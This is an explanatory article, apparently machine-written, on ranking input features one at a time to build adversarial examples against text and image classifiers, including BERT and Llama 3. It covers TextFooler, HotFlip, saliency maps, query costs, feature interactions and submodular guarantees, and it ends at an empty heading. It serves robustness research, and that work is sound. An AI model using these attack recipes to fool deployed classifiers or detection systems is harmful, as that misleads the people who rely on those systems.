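# Ranking Input Features One at a Time to Find Combined Adversarial Inputs

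## What is one-at-a-time ranking, and why search this way?

One-at-a-time ranking is a method for finding inputs on which a machine-learning model fails. The searcher changes one part of an input, records how much the model's output changes, restores that part, and repeats this for every other part. The searcher then combines the changes that had the largest effect on the output. Researchers have used this and similar methods since the mid-2010s, mainly against image and text classifiers.

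A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or zero to nine for a handwritten digit. It computes a score for each class, commonly a probability, and picks the class with the highest score. $F_y(x)$ denotes the score of class $y$ on input $x$. If $y$ is the correct class, the searcher tries to lower $F_y(x)$ until another class scores higher.

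An adversarial example is an input altered within stated limits so that the model gives a wrong or attacker-chosen output. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library of text attacks, gives an example. A sentiment classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but when "Spotless" replaces "Perfect", it rates the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

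The limits matter because anyone can turn a good review into a bad one by rewriting it. A common limit is a cap $k$ on the number of features that may change. A feature is one part of the input that can be changed separately, such as a pixel, a word, a token (the word or word-piece that a language model processes as a unit) or a table column. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) sets the cap as a percentage of an image's pixels. Text attacks usually also need a limit on how much the meaning changes. TextFooler, a widely used attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), accepts an altered text only if its measured similarity to the original stays above a threshold.

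Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, the rates at which a score changes as each number in the input changes. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Each submission is called a query, and the effort of a search is usually measured in queries. Jin and colleagues assume that the black-box attacker receives confidence scores with the predicted class. The ranking depends on these scores because, with class labels alone, most single changes would produce no visible difference, leaving little to rank.

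### Why not try every combination?

Suppose a text has $W$ words and each word has $T$ permitted substitutes. Every word can stay as it is or take one of $T$ other forms, so there are $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered texts, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out. For 20 words with 10 substitutes each, that is $11^{20} - 1$, or about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$. At a thousand queries a second, checking them all would take some 21 billion years. A cap of three changed words helps enormously and still leaves 1,159,200 texts for one sentence. (Finding the best combination is also provably hard in general, which is a matter for the theory further on.)

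Testing every substitution alone takes $20 \times 10 = 200$ queries.

### Score, rank, combine

The recipe has three steps:

1. Make each change alone, with all other features as they were, and record its single effect, which is the change in the model's score.
2. Rank the changes by single effect.
3. Combine changes from the top of the ranking until the model fails or the cap stops the search.

The last step comes in two forms. One-shot combination applies the top $k$ changes together, with no further scoring. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used it to generate adversarial examples in bulk for training a news classifier to resist them. They changed 20% of the characters in each training text and chose all the changes from one gradient computation. They then attacked the trained classifier with a slower and strictly stronger search, and they give this mismatch as the main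 reason its error under attack stayed unacceptably high.

Fixed-order search keeps the initial ranking of features but chooses each replacement based on the changes already made. TextFooler, for example, ranks words by how far the correct class's score drops when each is deleted, then discards function words such as "the" and "when". Starting with the top-ranked word, it gathers up to 50 near-synonyms with the same part of speech and tries each one in the text as altered so far. If any of them makes the classifier fail, TextFooler keeps the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the score most, if any does, and moves to the next word in the ranking.

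Text researchers call this word importance ranking. Eight of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt in their library use it. The library's label for it, "greedy with word importance ranking", is slightly misleading because greedy search is a different procedure. Greedy search tries every available change, keeps the best one, and then rescores all the remaining changes on the altered input before choosing the next. Beam search does the same but keeps several partial solutions at each step.

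Scoring the features again after a change takes more queries, but it helps when one change alters the value of the others. One-at-a-time ranking assumes this mostly doesn't happen (the independence assumption, which the next section states exactly). *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) argues that replacing words in order of importance can lead to poor adversarial examples with unnecessary changes. It still uses an importance ranking to decide which words to try, but does so within a beam search.

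When only one change is allowed, there is no need to assume that individual effects add up, because there is nothing to combine. *One Word is Enough* (2026) studies this case for neural search engines, where altering one word of a document can change its position in the results. The attacks succeed about half the time. They use gradients to help pick the word, so the ranking of words can still be wrong, but no error can come from adding effects together. The paper leaves changes of several words to future work.

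### What each search costs

According to Yoo and colleagues, the number of queries grows in proportion to $WT$ for fixed-order search, $W^2T$ for greedy search, and $bW^2T$ for beam search with $b$ partial solutions. The table gives upper limits for the text of 20 words with 10 substitutes each. These figures assume that each word changes at most once, and they leave out the one query on the unaltered text.

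| Search | Growth | At most 3 words changed | All 20 words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | $(T+1)^W$ | 1,159,200 | $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ |
| One-shot, every substitute tried alone | $WT$ | 201 | 201 |
| Fixed-order, words ranked by deletion | $WT$ | 50 | 220 |
| Greedy | $W^2T$ | 570 | 2,100 |
| Beam, $b = 4$ | $bW^2T$ | 1,680 | 7,800 |

Greedy search is practical for a sentence this short, but the gap between it and fixed-order search widens as the text gets longer. At 200 words, greedy search has to try 2,000 substitutions before it makes its first change and nearly as many before its second, whereas fixed-order search uses 200 queries for the ranking and then 10 for each word it visits. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the number of queries grew roughly linearly with length. Against BERT, a 2018 language model they had fine-tuned as a classifier, TextFooler used an average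 of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words, 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words, and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words, or about five to eight queries per word.

Later work has tried to reduce the opening round of one query per word. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, still count leaving out one word at a time among the most widely used selection methods in black-box text attacks. Their alternative removes whole sentences first, then looks for the important word inside the sentence whose removal hurt the classifier most. On long film reviews, its best setting cut the average number of queries per successful attack on DistilBERT, a slimmed-down BERT, from 425 to 362, with the success rate within a percentage point. Against Llama 3, a much larger language model, the sentence method took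 436 to 459 queries and the plain ranking took 430, so the saving depends on the model and the simple method remains hard to beat by much.

### Three ways to score a feature alone

**The gradient.** This is the white-box option and by far the cheapest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, in which the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

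$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$. One backward pass through the network, the same computation used in training, gives the weights $w$ for all pixels.

Nobody can change a letter by a small amount, so text needs an extra step. Ebrahimi and colleagues represent each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the character present. Swapping $a$ for $b$ then means taking 1 away in one place and adding 1 in another. Let $J$ be the model's loss, which rises as the score of the right class falls. The estimated gain from the swap at position $i$ is

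$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every swap at every position. Measuring each swap exactly takes one query, or nearly 14,000 queries for a 200-character text and a 70-symbol alphabet.

The gradient measures the slope at the starting point, but a swap is a full step away from it. *White-to-Black* (2019) notes that HotFlip's estimate of the best swap is not guaranteed to be correct, and describes a slower variant that checks promising swaps by running the model on them. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar compromise, in which the gradient supplies a shortlist of swaps and exact queries identify the best one. It also warns about a cruder rule that ranks words by the length of the gradient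 vector and ignores its direction. The length indicates how sensitive the score is to a word, but it can't predict the effect of a particular replacement.

**Deleting or masking.** A black-box attacker can remove feature $i$ and measure the drop,

$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without that feature. TextFooler adds a second term when the deletion alone already makes the classifier fail, namely the rise in the score of the class that took over. Other attacks put something supposedly neutral in the word's place, such as a mask or the token that stands for unknown words. The cost is one query per feature, however many substitutes there are. The score measures how much the model's answer relies on the feature being there.

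**Trying the actual replacements** takes $WT$ queries and measures each single effect directly. Some attacks combine ranking rules. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the gain from a word's best replacement by the change in score when the unknown-word token replaces that word.

Deletion and replacement can disagree badly, because removing a word and swapping it for another are different changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues give an example that shows how, although they did not compute deletion scores for it. A negative review calls "enigma" a "good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Changing "good" to "terrific" makes the classifier fail. But "good" is the one friendly word in a hostile sentence. Deleting it should, if anything, make the review look more negative,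 so a deletion ranking would put it near the bottom and the search might never reach it. (Such cases were rare under their strict rules on meaning. They could make only 41 adversarial examples with one or two word swaps, 2% of the correctly classified test set.)

The opposite error is to rank a word highly when no permitted replacement helps, which wastes queries. Deleting "superb" may change a review's score more than deleting any other word, but if every permitted synonym is just as positive, replacing it won't change the score.

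Some recent evidence favours the gradient where it is available. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which is about detecting altered texts, compares importance scores by how high they rank the words an attack changed. A gradient-based score did best across attack types, and one based on the model's attention weights did notably worse on word-level attacks. This is indirect support at most, because finding altered words after an attack is a different task from choosing which words to alter in a clean text.

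### From explaining images to attacking them

The gradient score and the masking score both began as tools for explaining image classifiers. Simonyan and colleagues called their ranking of pixels a saliency map and meant it to show where in a picture the network found its object. They noted that the map could also be read as showing which pixels "need to be changed the least" to affect the class score the most, which is almost what an attacker wants to know.

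The masking score has a precursor from the same year. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square over a photograph and plotting the probability of the correct class at each position. That probability fell sharply when the square covered a Pomeranian's face, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball".

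Papernot and colleagues used the explanatory map to choose changes to the input. Simonyan and colleagues had taken absolute values, which show where the important pixels are but not whether to brighten or darken them. The adversarial saliency map keeps the signs. When the attacker is brightening pixels, a pixel scores above zero only if brightening it would raise the model's output for the attacker's chosen class and lower the combined output for the other classes. Papernot and colleagues also recomputed the map after every change, so their attack was a greedy search from the start. The one-shot and fixed-order forms skip that step to reduce computation. By 2019 the term "saliency" was also being used for text, as in the "word saliency" in the title of Ren and colleagues' paper.

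## What does the method assume about features?

One-at-a-time ranking relies on each change having roughly the same effect alongside others as it has alone.

A little notation makes the assumption exact. Number the available changes from 1 to $n$, where each change is one particular edit, such as swapping "Perfect" for "Spotless". Let $g$ be the score the attacker wants to raise, for example the probability of a wrong class, and let $x_S$ be the input $x$ with every change in the set $S$ applied. The joint effect of $S$ is

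$$f(S) = g(x_S) - g(x), \qquad f(\varnothing) = 0$$

and the single effect of change $i$ is $f(\{i\})$, or $f(i)$ for short. The independence assumption is that, for every set $S$,

$$f(S) = \sum_{i \in S} f(i)$$

Put differently, adding change $i$ raises the score by $f(i)$ whatever other changes are already there.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) defines $f$ slightly differently. There, $f(S)$ is the highest score that any permitted edits to the word positions in $S$ can reach. This $f$ never falls as $S$ grows, because leaving a word alone is always permitted. With fixed changes, $f$ can fall because one change can cancel another.

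For two changes, the interaction is

$$I(i,j) = f(\{i,j\}) - f(i) - f(j)$$

An interaction is positive when changing two features together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when the effect is smaller. Measuring it takes four queries: the original input, each change alone, and both changes together. One-at-a-time testing omits the fourth query, so it can't measure the interaction.

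Experimenters debated whether to test one factor at a time long before machine learning. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace the debate to the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, where in the nineteenth century John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert used factorial designs, which try every combination of treatments. Many researchers still preferred to investigate one question at a time, and in the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that only factorial designs could give information about interactions. His advice is hard to follow here because $n$ changes have $2^n$ combinations.

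Checking every pair can also miss interactions. Suppose three changes raise the score by 1 when applied together and do nothing otherwise. Each change alone and each pair has an effect of 0, so every pairwise interaction measured on the original input is 0. But once the third change is in place, the first two have an interaction of 1. The general definition in Tsang and colleagues covers this case. Under that definition, a function has an interaction among a group of features unless it is a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature of the group.

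### A small example

Suppose an attacker may make two changes and needs a gain of 5. There are four changes to choose from, with single effects A = 3, B = 2, C = 0.5 and D = 0.5. Two of the pairs interact:

| Pair | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| C and D | 1 | 6 | +5 |

The ranking puts A and B on top. Their individual effects add up to 5, exactly what the attacker needs, but their combined effect is only 3.2, so the attack fails. The attack would have succeeded with C and D, which are tied for last place.

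Greedy search doesn't help much here. Suppose the other four pairs have no interaction, so A with either C or D gives 3.5, and B with either gives 2.5. After choosing A, greedy search rescores the remaining features, and B now adds only 0.2, while C and D add 0.5 each. The search ends at 3.5, which is better than 3.2 but still a failure. Finding the successful pair requires testing C and D together.

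### Independence is more than the ranking needs

If effects add up, the ranking is exactly right, because the $k$ changes with the largest single effects also have the largest combined effect. The ranking can also be right when effects don't add up. For example, if the combined effect of every pair were 70% of the sum of its single effects, the top two changes would still be the best pair.

So the attacker needs a weaker condition than independence, that the top $k$ single changes together have an effect close to the best that any $k$ changes can achieve. Suppose the joint effect of C and D were 3 instead of 6. The interactions would still be large, at −1.8 and +2, but the joint effect of A and B would be only 0.3 below that of the best pair. No pair would reach 5, so the ranking would not cause the attacker to miss a successful attack. Interactions hurt the method when they change which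 sets have the largest joint effects. Lei and colleagues replace independence with an assumption of diminishing returns, called submodularity, which the next section covers.

"Independence" also has a separate, statistical meaning. Features are statistically independent if knowing one gives you no information about the others. Even then, ranking features one at a time can miss the best set. Toussaint (1971), in *Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition*, gave a counterexample in which the features are independent within each class but the best subset leaves out the best single feature. His result is about choosing features for a classifier rather than attacking one, but both involve using scores for single features to choose a set.

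### AND, redundancy and XOR

Three patterns cover most of what can go wrong with a pair.

In the AND pattern, two changes work together but neither works alone. C and D are a mild case. In a pure case, each change has an effect of 0 on its own, so the ranking cannot distinguish them from edits that do nothing. Fixed-order search has the same problem. For example, TextFooler keeps a substitute only if it lowers the correct class's score, so it would discard the first change in such a pair and never try the second with it.

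Redundancy between words produces this pattern too. Suppose a review calls a film "wonderful" and "touching", and either word is enough for the classifier to rate the review as positive. Deleting either one changes little because the other is still there, so both words get a deletion score near zero even though the prediction depends on them. This still matters because recent attacks such as *RedHerring Attack* (2025) choose their words by that score.

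Changes can also be redundant, in which case their individual scores overstate their combined effect. If a positive rating rests on the phrase "highly recommended", editing either word may break the phrase, and editing the other then adds nothing. Both edits rank high, so the attacker makes two changes for the effect of one. A and B are partly redundant in this sense.

In an XOR ("exclusive or") pattern, two changes that each work alone cancel when combined. For example, changing "always" to "never" in "always good" makes the comment negative, and so does changing "good" to "bad", but doing both gives "never bad", which is praise again. An attack that has to preserve meaning could not use these edits, but the edits it could use can cancel in the same way. One-shot combination can apply both changes and lose their effect. A fixed-order search usually avoids this, because it tests the second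 change after making the first and can leave it out if it weakens the attack.

With effects of 0 or 1, the patterns look like this:

| Pattern | First change alone | Second change alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, or deleting two redundant words | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Redundant changes | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

### What a single test leaves out

The Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by a polynomial, gives a more precise account of what each kind of score contains. Suppose that $g$ is smooth and that change $i$ moves the $i$-th input number by $\Delta_i$. Then

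$$f(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \left( g_i \Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2} g_{ii} \Delta_i^2 + \cdots \right) + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}} g_{ij} \Delta_i \Delta_j + \cdots$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the score in feature $i$, $g_{ii}$ is the rate at which that slope changes as feature $i$ itself changes, and $g_{ij}$ is the rate at which it changes as feature $j$ changes. All these derivatives are taken at the original input.

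Now test change $i$ alone. Every other $\Delta_j$ is zero, so every cross term contains a zero and drops out. The test measures the whole first bracket for feature $i$, curvature included, and no cross terms. A gradient score keeps only the first term of the bracket. To second order, the missing interaction is

$$I(i,j) \approx g_{ij} \Delta_i \Delta_j$$

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) used this decomposition in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* to compare fourteen methods that explain a model's output by scoring its input features. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the first-order term. Blanking out one feature adds that feature's own higher-order terms. Blanking out a patch of an image also includes the interactions among the pixels in the patch, but not those between the patch and the rest of the image.

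A network represents a word as a list of numbers, and replacing the word changes many of them at once. A single-word test therefore includes interactions among that word's numbers but leaves out interactions with changes to other words.

The formula also implies that the effects of small enough changes should nearly add up, as independence requires, because halving every change halves the first-order terms but quarters the second-order ones. A slight change in a pixel's brightness is more likely to be small enough than a new word is. Lei and colleagues show that a first-order approximation turns their $f(S)$ into a sum of fixed weights, $\sum_{i \in S} w_i$, where $w_i$ is the best first-order gain available at position $i$. Picking the largest weights then solves the approximate problem exactly. Lei and colleagues doubt that the approximation suits text, because the vectors of two synonyms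 may not be close together, and they blame it for the weak results of attacks that rely on the gradient alone.

Everything above measures effects relative to the original input, and a different reference point can give different effects. Consider a function that equals 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Starting with neither, adding one feature has no effect. Starting with both, removing one changes the output by −1. Averaged over both states of the other feature, adding one raises the output by ½. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that effects can move freely between single-feature terms and interaction terms without changing a model's predictions. The size of an interaction between two features therefore means little unless the reference is specified.

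Deletion scores can cause confusion here because they include some interactions between words. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) expands the model around a blank input instead of the original one. In that expansion, a word's deletion score is its own effect plus all its interactions with the words still present. The deletion score of "not" in "not good" therefore reflects the presence of "good", but not the interaction a combined attack depends on, which is what would happen if the attacker deleted or replaced "good" as well.

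### A network that computes AND

As a small example, Papernot and colleagues trained a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output to compute the logical AND. The output should be 1 if both inputs round to 1, and 0 otherwise. At $(1, 0.37)$ the output is 0.11. Increasing the second input slightly, to 0.43, raises the output to 0.95, although 0.43 still rounds to 0 and the correct output is still 0.

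So one small change is enough at that point, where the derivative with respect to the second input is large. The derivative is small when either input is near 0. Papernot and colleagues take this to mean that an attacker should concentrate on features with large derivatives.

In the same network, the derivative at $(1, 0)$ is small, so a gradient ranking gives the second input a low score. But raising that input all the way to 1 turns the output on, as AND requires, so testing the full change reveals the input's effect. At $(0, 0)$, the full test fails too. Only raising both inputs to 1 turns the output on, and raising either one alone leaves it near 0, so no single-input test from that starting point reveals that the pair is worth trying.

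### Why ReLU networks interact

The Taylor argument seems hard to apply to many image networks because they use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning its input space divides into regions with flat sides and its output is a linear function within each region. Second derivatives are therefore zero inside every region and undefined on the boundaries. If interactions are cross terms and the cross terms are zero, such a network would seem to have no interactions.

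It does have them, because a real change can cross a boundary. One unit is enough to show this:

$$h(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

At $(0,0)$ the output is 0. Raising either input alone to 1 still gives 0, and raising both gives 1, which is the AND pattern with an interaction of +1. The second derivatives are zero everywhere except on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, where the function bends. Raising both inputs to 1 moves the point across that line. Two units are enough for XOR, since $\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 when both are.

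The effects of two feature changes add exactly if the original input, the two inputs with one change each, and the input with both changes all lie in the same linear region. Otherwise the effects may not add exactly, and the derivatives at the original input don't show whether they do.

This has caused trouble for people who look for interactions. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out that earlier methods based on second derivatives fail to detect any interaction in ReLU networks. Its remedy is to replace each ReLU after training with SoftPlus, a rounded version that has useful second derivatives:

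$$s_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the curve is to the original ReLU. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for finding interacting parts of images, also smooths ReLU, but uses a different function because it gave less noisy explanations.

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, leave the network unchanged and instead smooth its output by averaging over random points around the input. One of their tests shows how misleading a local view can be. They trained a ReLU network to memorise the function $K x_1 x_2$, with $K$ equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants of the plane. Starting from the origin, changing one input alone leaves this function at zero, but changing both by 1 unit raises it by 5, 10 or 12 or lowers it by 3, depending on the directions. Their smoothed estimate of the interaction at the origin was close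 to 2.5, the average of the four constants, at all but the smallest amounts of smoothing. That average summarises the neighbourhood fairly, but an attacker would care more about which direction gives the gain of 12.

Torop and colleagues also tested how well second-order terms help predict an image classifier's score for the chosen class. They predicted the score at random points within a fixed distance of an image, first from a smoothed gradient alone and then with second-order terms added. At the largest distance they tried, the extra terms cut the mean squared error from 0.49 to 0.12 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and by a factor of almost six on handwritten digits. These terms include each pixel's own curvature as well as interactions between pixels, so not all of the improvement comes from interactions.

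Adding second-order terms improved the attacks far less than it improved the approximation of the score. In tests by Torop and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a medium-strength attack left 15% of predictions unchanged with the second-order terms and 17% without them. At the largest strength, the first-order attack did better, leaving no predictions unchanged, while the second-order attack left 4.5% unchanged. A first-order model can therefore describe the score poorly and still be useful for attacking it. This is the difference between independence and the weaker condition. However, these attacks spread small changes over the whole image, so the result may not apply to choosing a few pixels or words.

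### The scale of the score

Whether two changes interact also depends on the units of the score. A classifier with two classes commonly computes a number $z$, the log-odds, and converts it to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose that two changes each add 2 to the log-odds, whether or not the other is present. On that scale the interaction is zero. In probabilities, it depends on where the input starts:

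| Starting log-odds | Starting probability | Gain from one change | Gain from both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.48 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | −0.28 |

The curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steepest in the middle and flat at both ends. From log-odds of −4, the first change moves the input to a steeper part of the curve, where the second change has a larger effect on the probability. From 0, the first change moves the input to a flatter part, where the second change has a smaller effect. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) makes a related point about logistic regression, the simplest model of this kind. The model's weights show the direction of each feature's influence, but they do not add up to the predicted probability.

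When the effects of feature changes add in log-odds, they can still interact in probability, but this interaction does not change the ranking. Probability always rises with log-odds, so the changes that raise the log-odds most also raise the probability most, whether made alone or together. The same holds for any score that is an increasing function of a sum. For example, a ReLU network whose log-odds add exactly in some region can show interactions in its probabilities there, and an attacker can ignore them.

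One practical problem is precision. If the log-odds start at −20 and two changes each add 10, either change alone raises the probability by less than 0.00005, but together they raise it by 0.5. This looks like the AND pattern, and an attacker who sees probabilities rounded to four decimal places can't tell the difference. The ranking would have worked with unrounded probabilities or log-odds.

The other problem is that with more than two classes, the probability of one class depends on the scores of all of them. A change that raises the target class's score by 2 and another class's score by 5 can rank high on the first measure while making the target less probable.

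Papernot and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Few single pixels meet both conditions of their saliency map (raise the target class, lower the others combined), so they scored pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes combined, and a second has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one condition, but their sums, 4.5 and −5.9, meet both. Both pixels are needed, as in an AND, but that need comes entirely from the saliency map's conditions. The score adds the two pixels' derivatives, so it does not reveal whether the network combines the pixels in some other way.

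Rescaling the score cannot fix the ranking in the example with A, B, C and D. If some increasing function of the score made all effects additive, A would still have a larger effect than C on the new scale, and B a larger effect than D. A and B together would then have a larger effect than C and D together, but in the example they do not.

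## When does theory guarantee a good result?

When the effects of individual changes add up, ranking finds the best set of changes. For classifiers in general, no known efficient method always finds it. Lei and colleagues prove that choosing the best set of replacements is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for many well-known problems that currently have none. Their proof starts from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to $W$. They put one number in each position of an input, let the attacker replace any of them with zero, and use a classifier whose score peaks when the remaining numbers total $W$. An attacker who could always find the highest-scoring input could therefore solve any subset-sum problem.

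This is a worst case over all classifiers, and a particular classifier may be much easier to attack. The easiest to attack is one whose score is a sum of fixed weights, as in the first-order approximation. The useful theory covers cases between these extremes by assuming diminishing returns instead of additivity.

### Diminishing returns

A set function $f$ is submodular if, whenever $X$ is contained in $Y$ and change $e$ is not in $Y$,

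$$f(X \cup \{e\}) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(Y \cup \{e\}) - f(Y)$$

In other words, a change helps by the same amount or less when more changes have already been made. The function is monotone if adding changes never lowers its value, so that $f(X) \le f(Y)$ whenever $X \subseteq Y$.

For example, suppose a classifier looks for three cues, p, q and r, and adds 1 to the score of the wrong class for each cue that appears at least once. The attacker has three changes:

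| Change | Cues it introduces | Gain alone | Gain after change 1 | Gain after both others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p and q | 2 | – | 1 |
| 2 | q and r | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | r | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No gain ever grows as changes accumulate, so $f$ is submodular. It is also monotone, because no change removes a cue.

Submodularity rules out positive interactions between any two changes, whatever other changes are present. It therefore allows redundant changes but not the AND pattern. The XOR pattern is submodular but not monotone, because the second change undoes the effect of the first.

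### The guarantee for greedy search

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if $f$ is monotone and submodular, greedy search for $k$ changes achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with $k$ changes. Lei and colleagues apply this result to text attacks.

The proof is short. Let $S_t$ be the greedy set after $t$ steps and $S^*$ the best set of $k$ changes. Adding all of $S^*$ to $S_t$ takes at most $k$ additions and, by monotonicity, gives a score of at least $f(S^*)$. By submodularity, none of these additions gains more than it would if made directly after $S_t$, and greedy search picks the change that gains most at that point. So

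$$f(S^*) - f(S_t) \;\le\; k\,\big[f(S_{t+1}) - f(S_t)\big]$$

Each step therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap. After $k$ steps, at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the gap is left, which is less than $1/e$.

The argument for the 63% guarantee relies on recomputing the scores at every step, so the guarantee does not cover one-shot combination, which computes all its scores on the original input.

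No other efficient method can guarantee more than 63% in general. *On Maximization of Weakly Modular Functions* (Sakaue, 2018) cites a proof by Nemhauser and Wolsey that this limit holds for every polynomial-time method that can access $f$ only by evaluating it on sets, as a black-box attacker must.

Even a large share of the best gain may not make the model fail. If failure takes a gain of 5 and the best set gains 6, greedy search is guaranteed a gain of only 3.8. It is guaranteed to succeed only if the best set gains at least 7.9. Greedy search makes the same choices under any increasing rescaling of the score, so the guarantee holds if $f$ is monotone and submodular on one such scale, although the 63% then refers to gains on that scale.

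Another complication in text attacks is that each word can take only one of its substitutes. Suppose word 1 can become $a$, which introduces cue p and gains an extra 0.01, or $b$, which introduces cue q. Word 2 can become $c$, which introduces only cue p. Each cue is worth 1. Greedy search picks $a$ for 1.01, after which $c$ adds nothing, but $b$ and $c$ together would have gained 2. So greedy search can get as little as half of the optimum even when $f$ is monotone and submodular. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, quote $1 - 1/e$ for this setting too, which is too high.

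The problem does not arise for Lei and colleagues' $f(S)$, which is the best score over every combination of substitutes at the positions in $S$. But computing $f(S)$ means searching those combinations, and there are $11^{10}$, or about 26 billion, for ten positions with ten substitutes each. Practical attacks instead keep the substitutes they have already chosen, as greedy search did in the example.

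### What one-shot combination can promise

Let $R$ be the $k$ changes with the largest single effects and $i_1$ the top-ranked change. If $f$ is monotone and submodular, then

$$f(S^*) \;\le\; \sum_{i \in S^*} f(i) \;\le\; \sum_{i \in R} f(i) \;\le\; k\,f(i_1) \;\le\; k\,f(R)$$

The first step uses submodularity, the second and third use the ranking, and the last uses monotonicity. One-shot combination therefore achieves at least $1/k$ of the optimum. For ten changes, this guarantees only 10% of the optimum, which the top-ranked change would achieve alone.

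The chain also shows that if $f$ is submodular, no $k$ changes can gain more than the sum of the top $k$ single effects. The attacker can measure $f(R)$ with one extra query and divide it by this sum to get a lower bound on the fraction of the optimum achieved. If the single effects sum to 8 and the joint effect is 6, the attacker has at least 75% of the optimum. This limit on the gain can fail when changes have a larger effect together than the sum of their single effects. In the earlier example with A, B, C and D, the top two single effects sum to 5, but C and D together gain 6.

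Curvature gives a better guarantee when redundancy is mild. It measures the largest share of its single effect that any change can lose to redundancy. With $V$ the set of all available changes, *Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints* (2013) defines it as

$$c = 1 - \min_{i \in V} \frac{f(V) - f(V \setminus \{i\})}{f(i)}$$

Curvature is 0 exactly when effects add up, and 1 when some change adds nothing once all the others are in place. Every change keeps at least $1 - c$ of its single effect in any company, so

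$$f(R) \;\ge\; (1-c) \sum_{i \in R} f(i) \;\ge\; (1-c)\,f(S^*)$$

If no change ever loses more than a fifth of its effect, one-shot combination achieves at least 80% of the optimum.

One fully redundant change anywhere in the input makes $c$ equal to 1, even if no good attack would use it. *A New Approximation Guarantee for Monotone Submodular Function Maximization via Discrete Convexity* (2017) points out that curvature can be close to 1 even where greedy search is optimal. For example, if the score is the square root of the number of changes made, all sets of size $k$ are equally good, so any search that picks $k$ changes is optimal. But with 100 available changes, the curvature is 0.95 and the guarantee is only 5%.

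Other bounds depend on how much the changes overlap. In the example with cues, if no cue comes from more than $r$ of the chosen changes, the sum of single effects counts each cue at most $r$ times, so one-shot combination achieves at least $1/r$ of the optimum. Sakaue proves the inequality behind this for weighted cues. *Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions* (2013) considers scores that are sums of square roots of weighted totals. For these scores, the single effects of $k$ changes sum to at most $\sqrt{k}$ times their joint effect, which guarantees about 32% of the optimum for ten changes.

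### Ten duplicates

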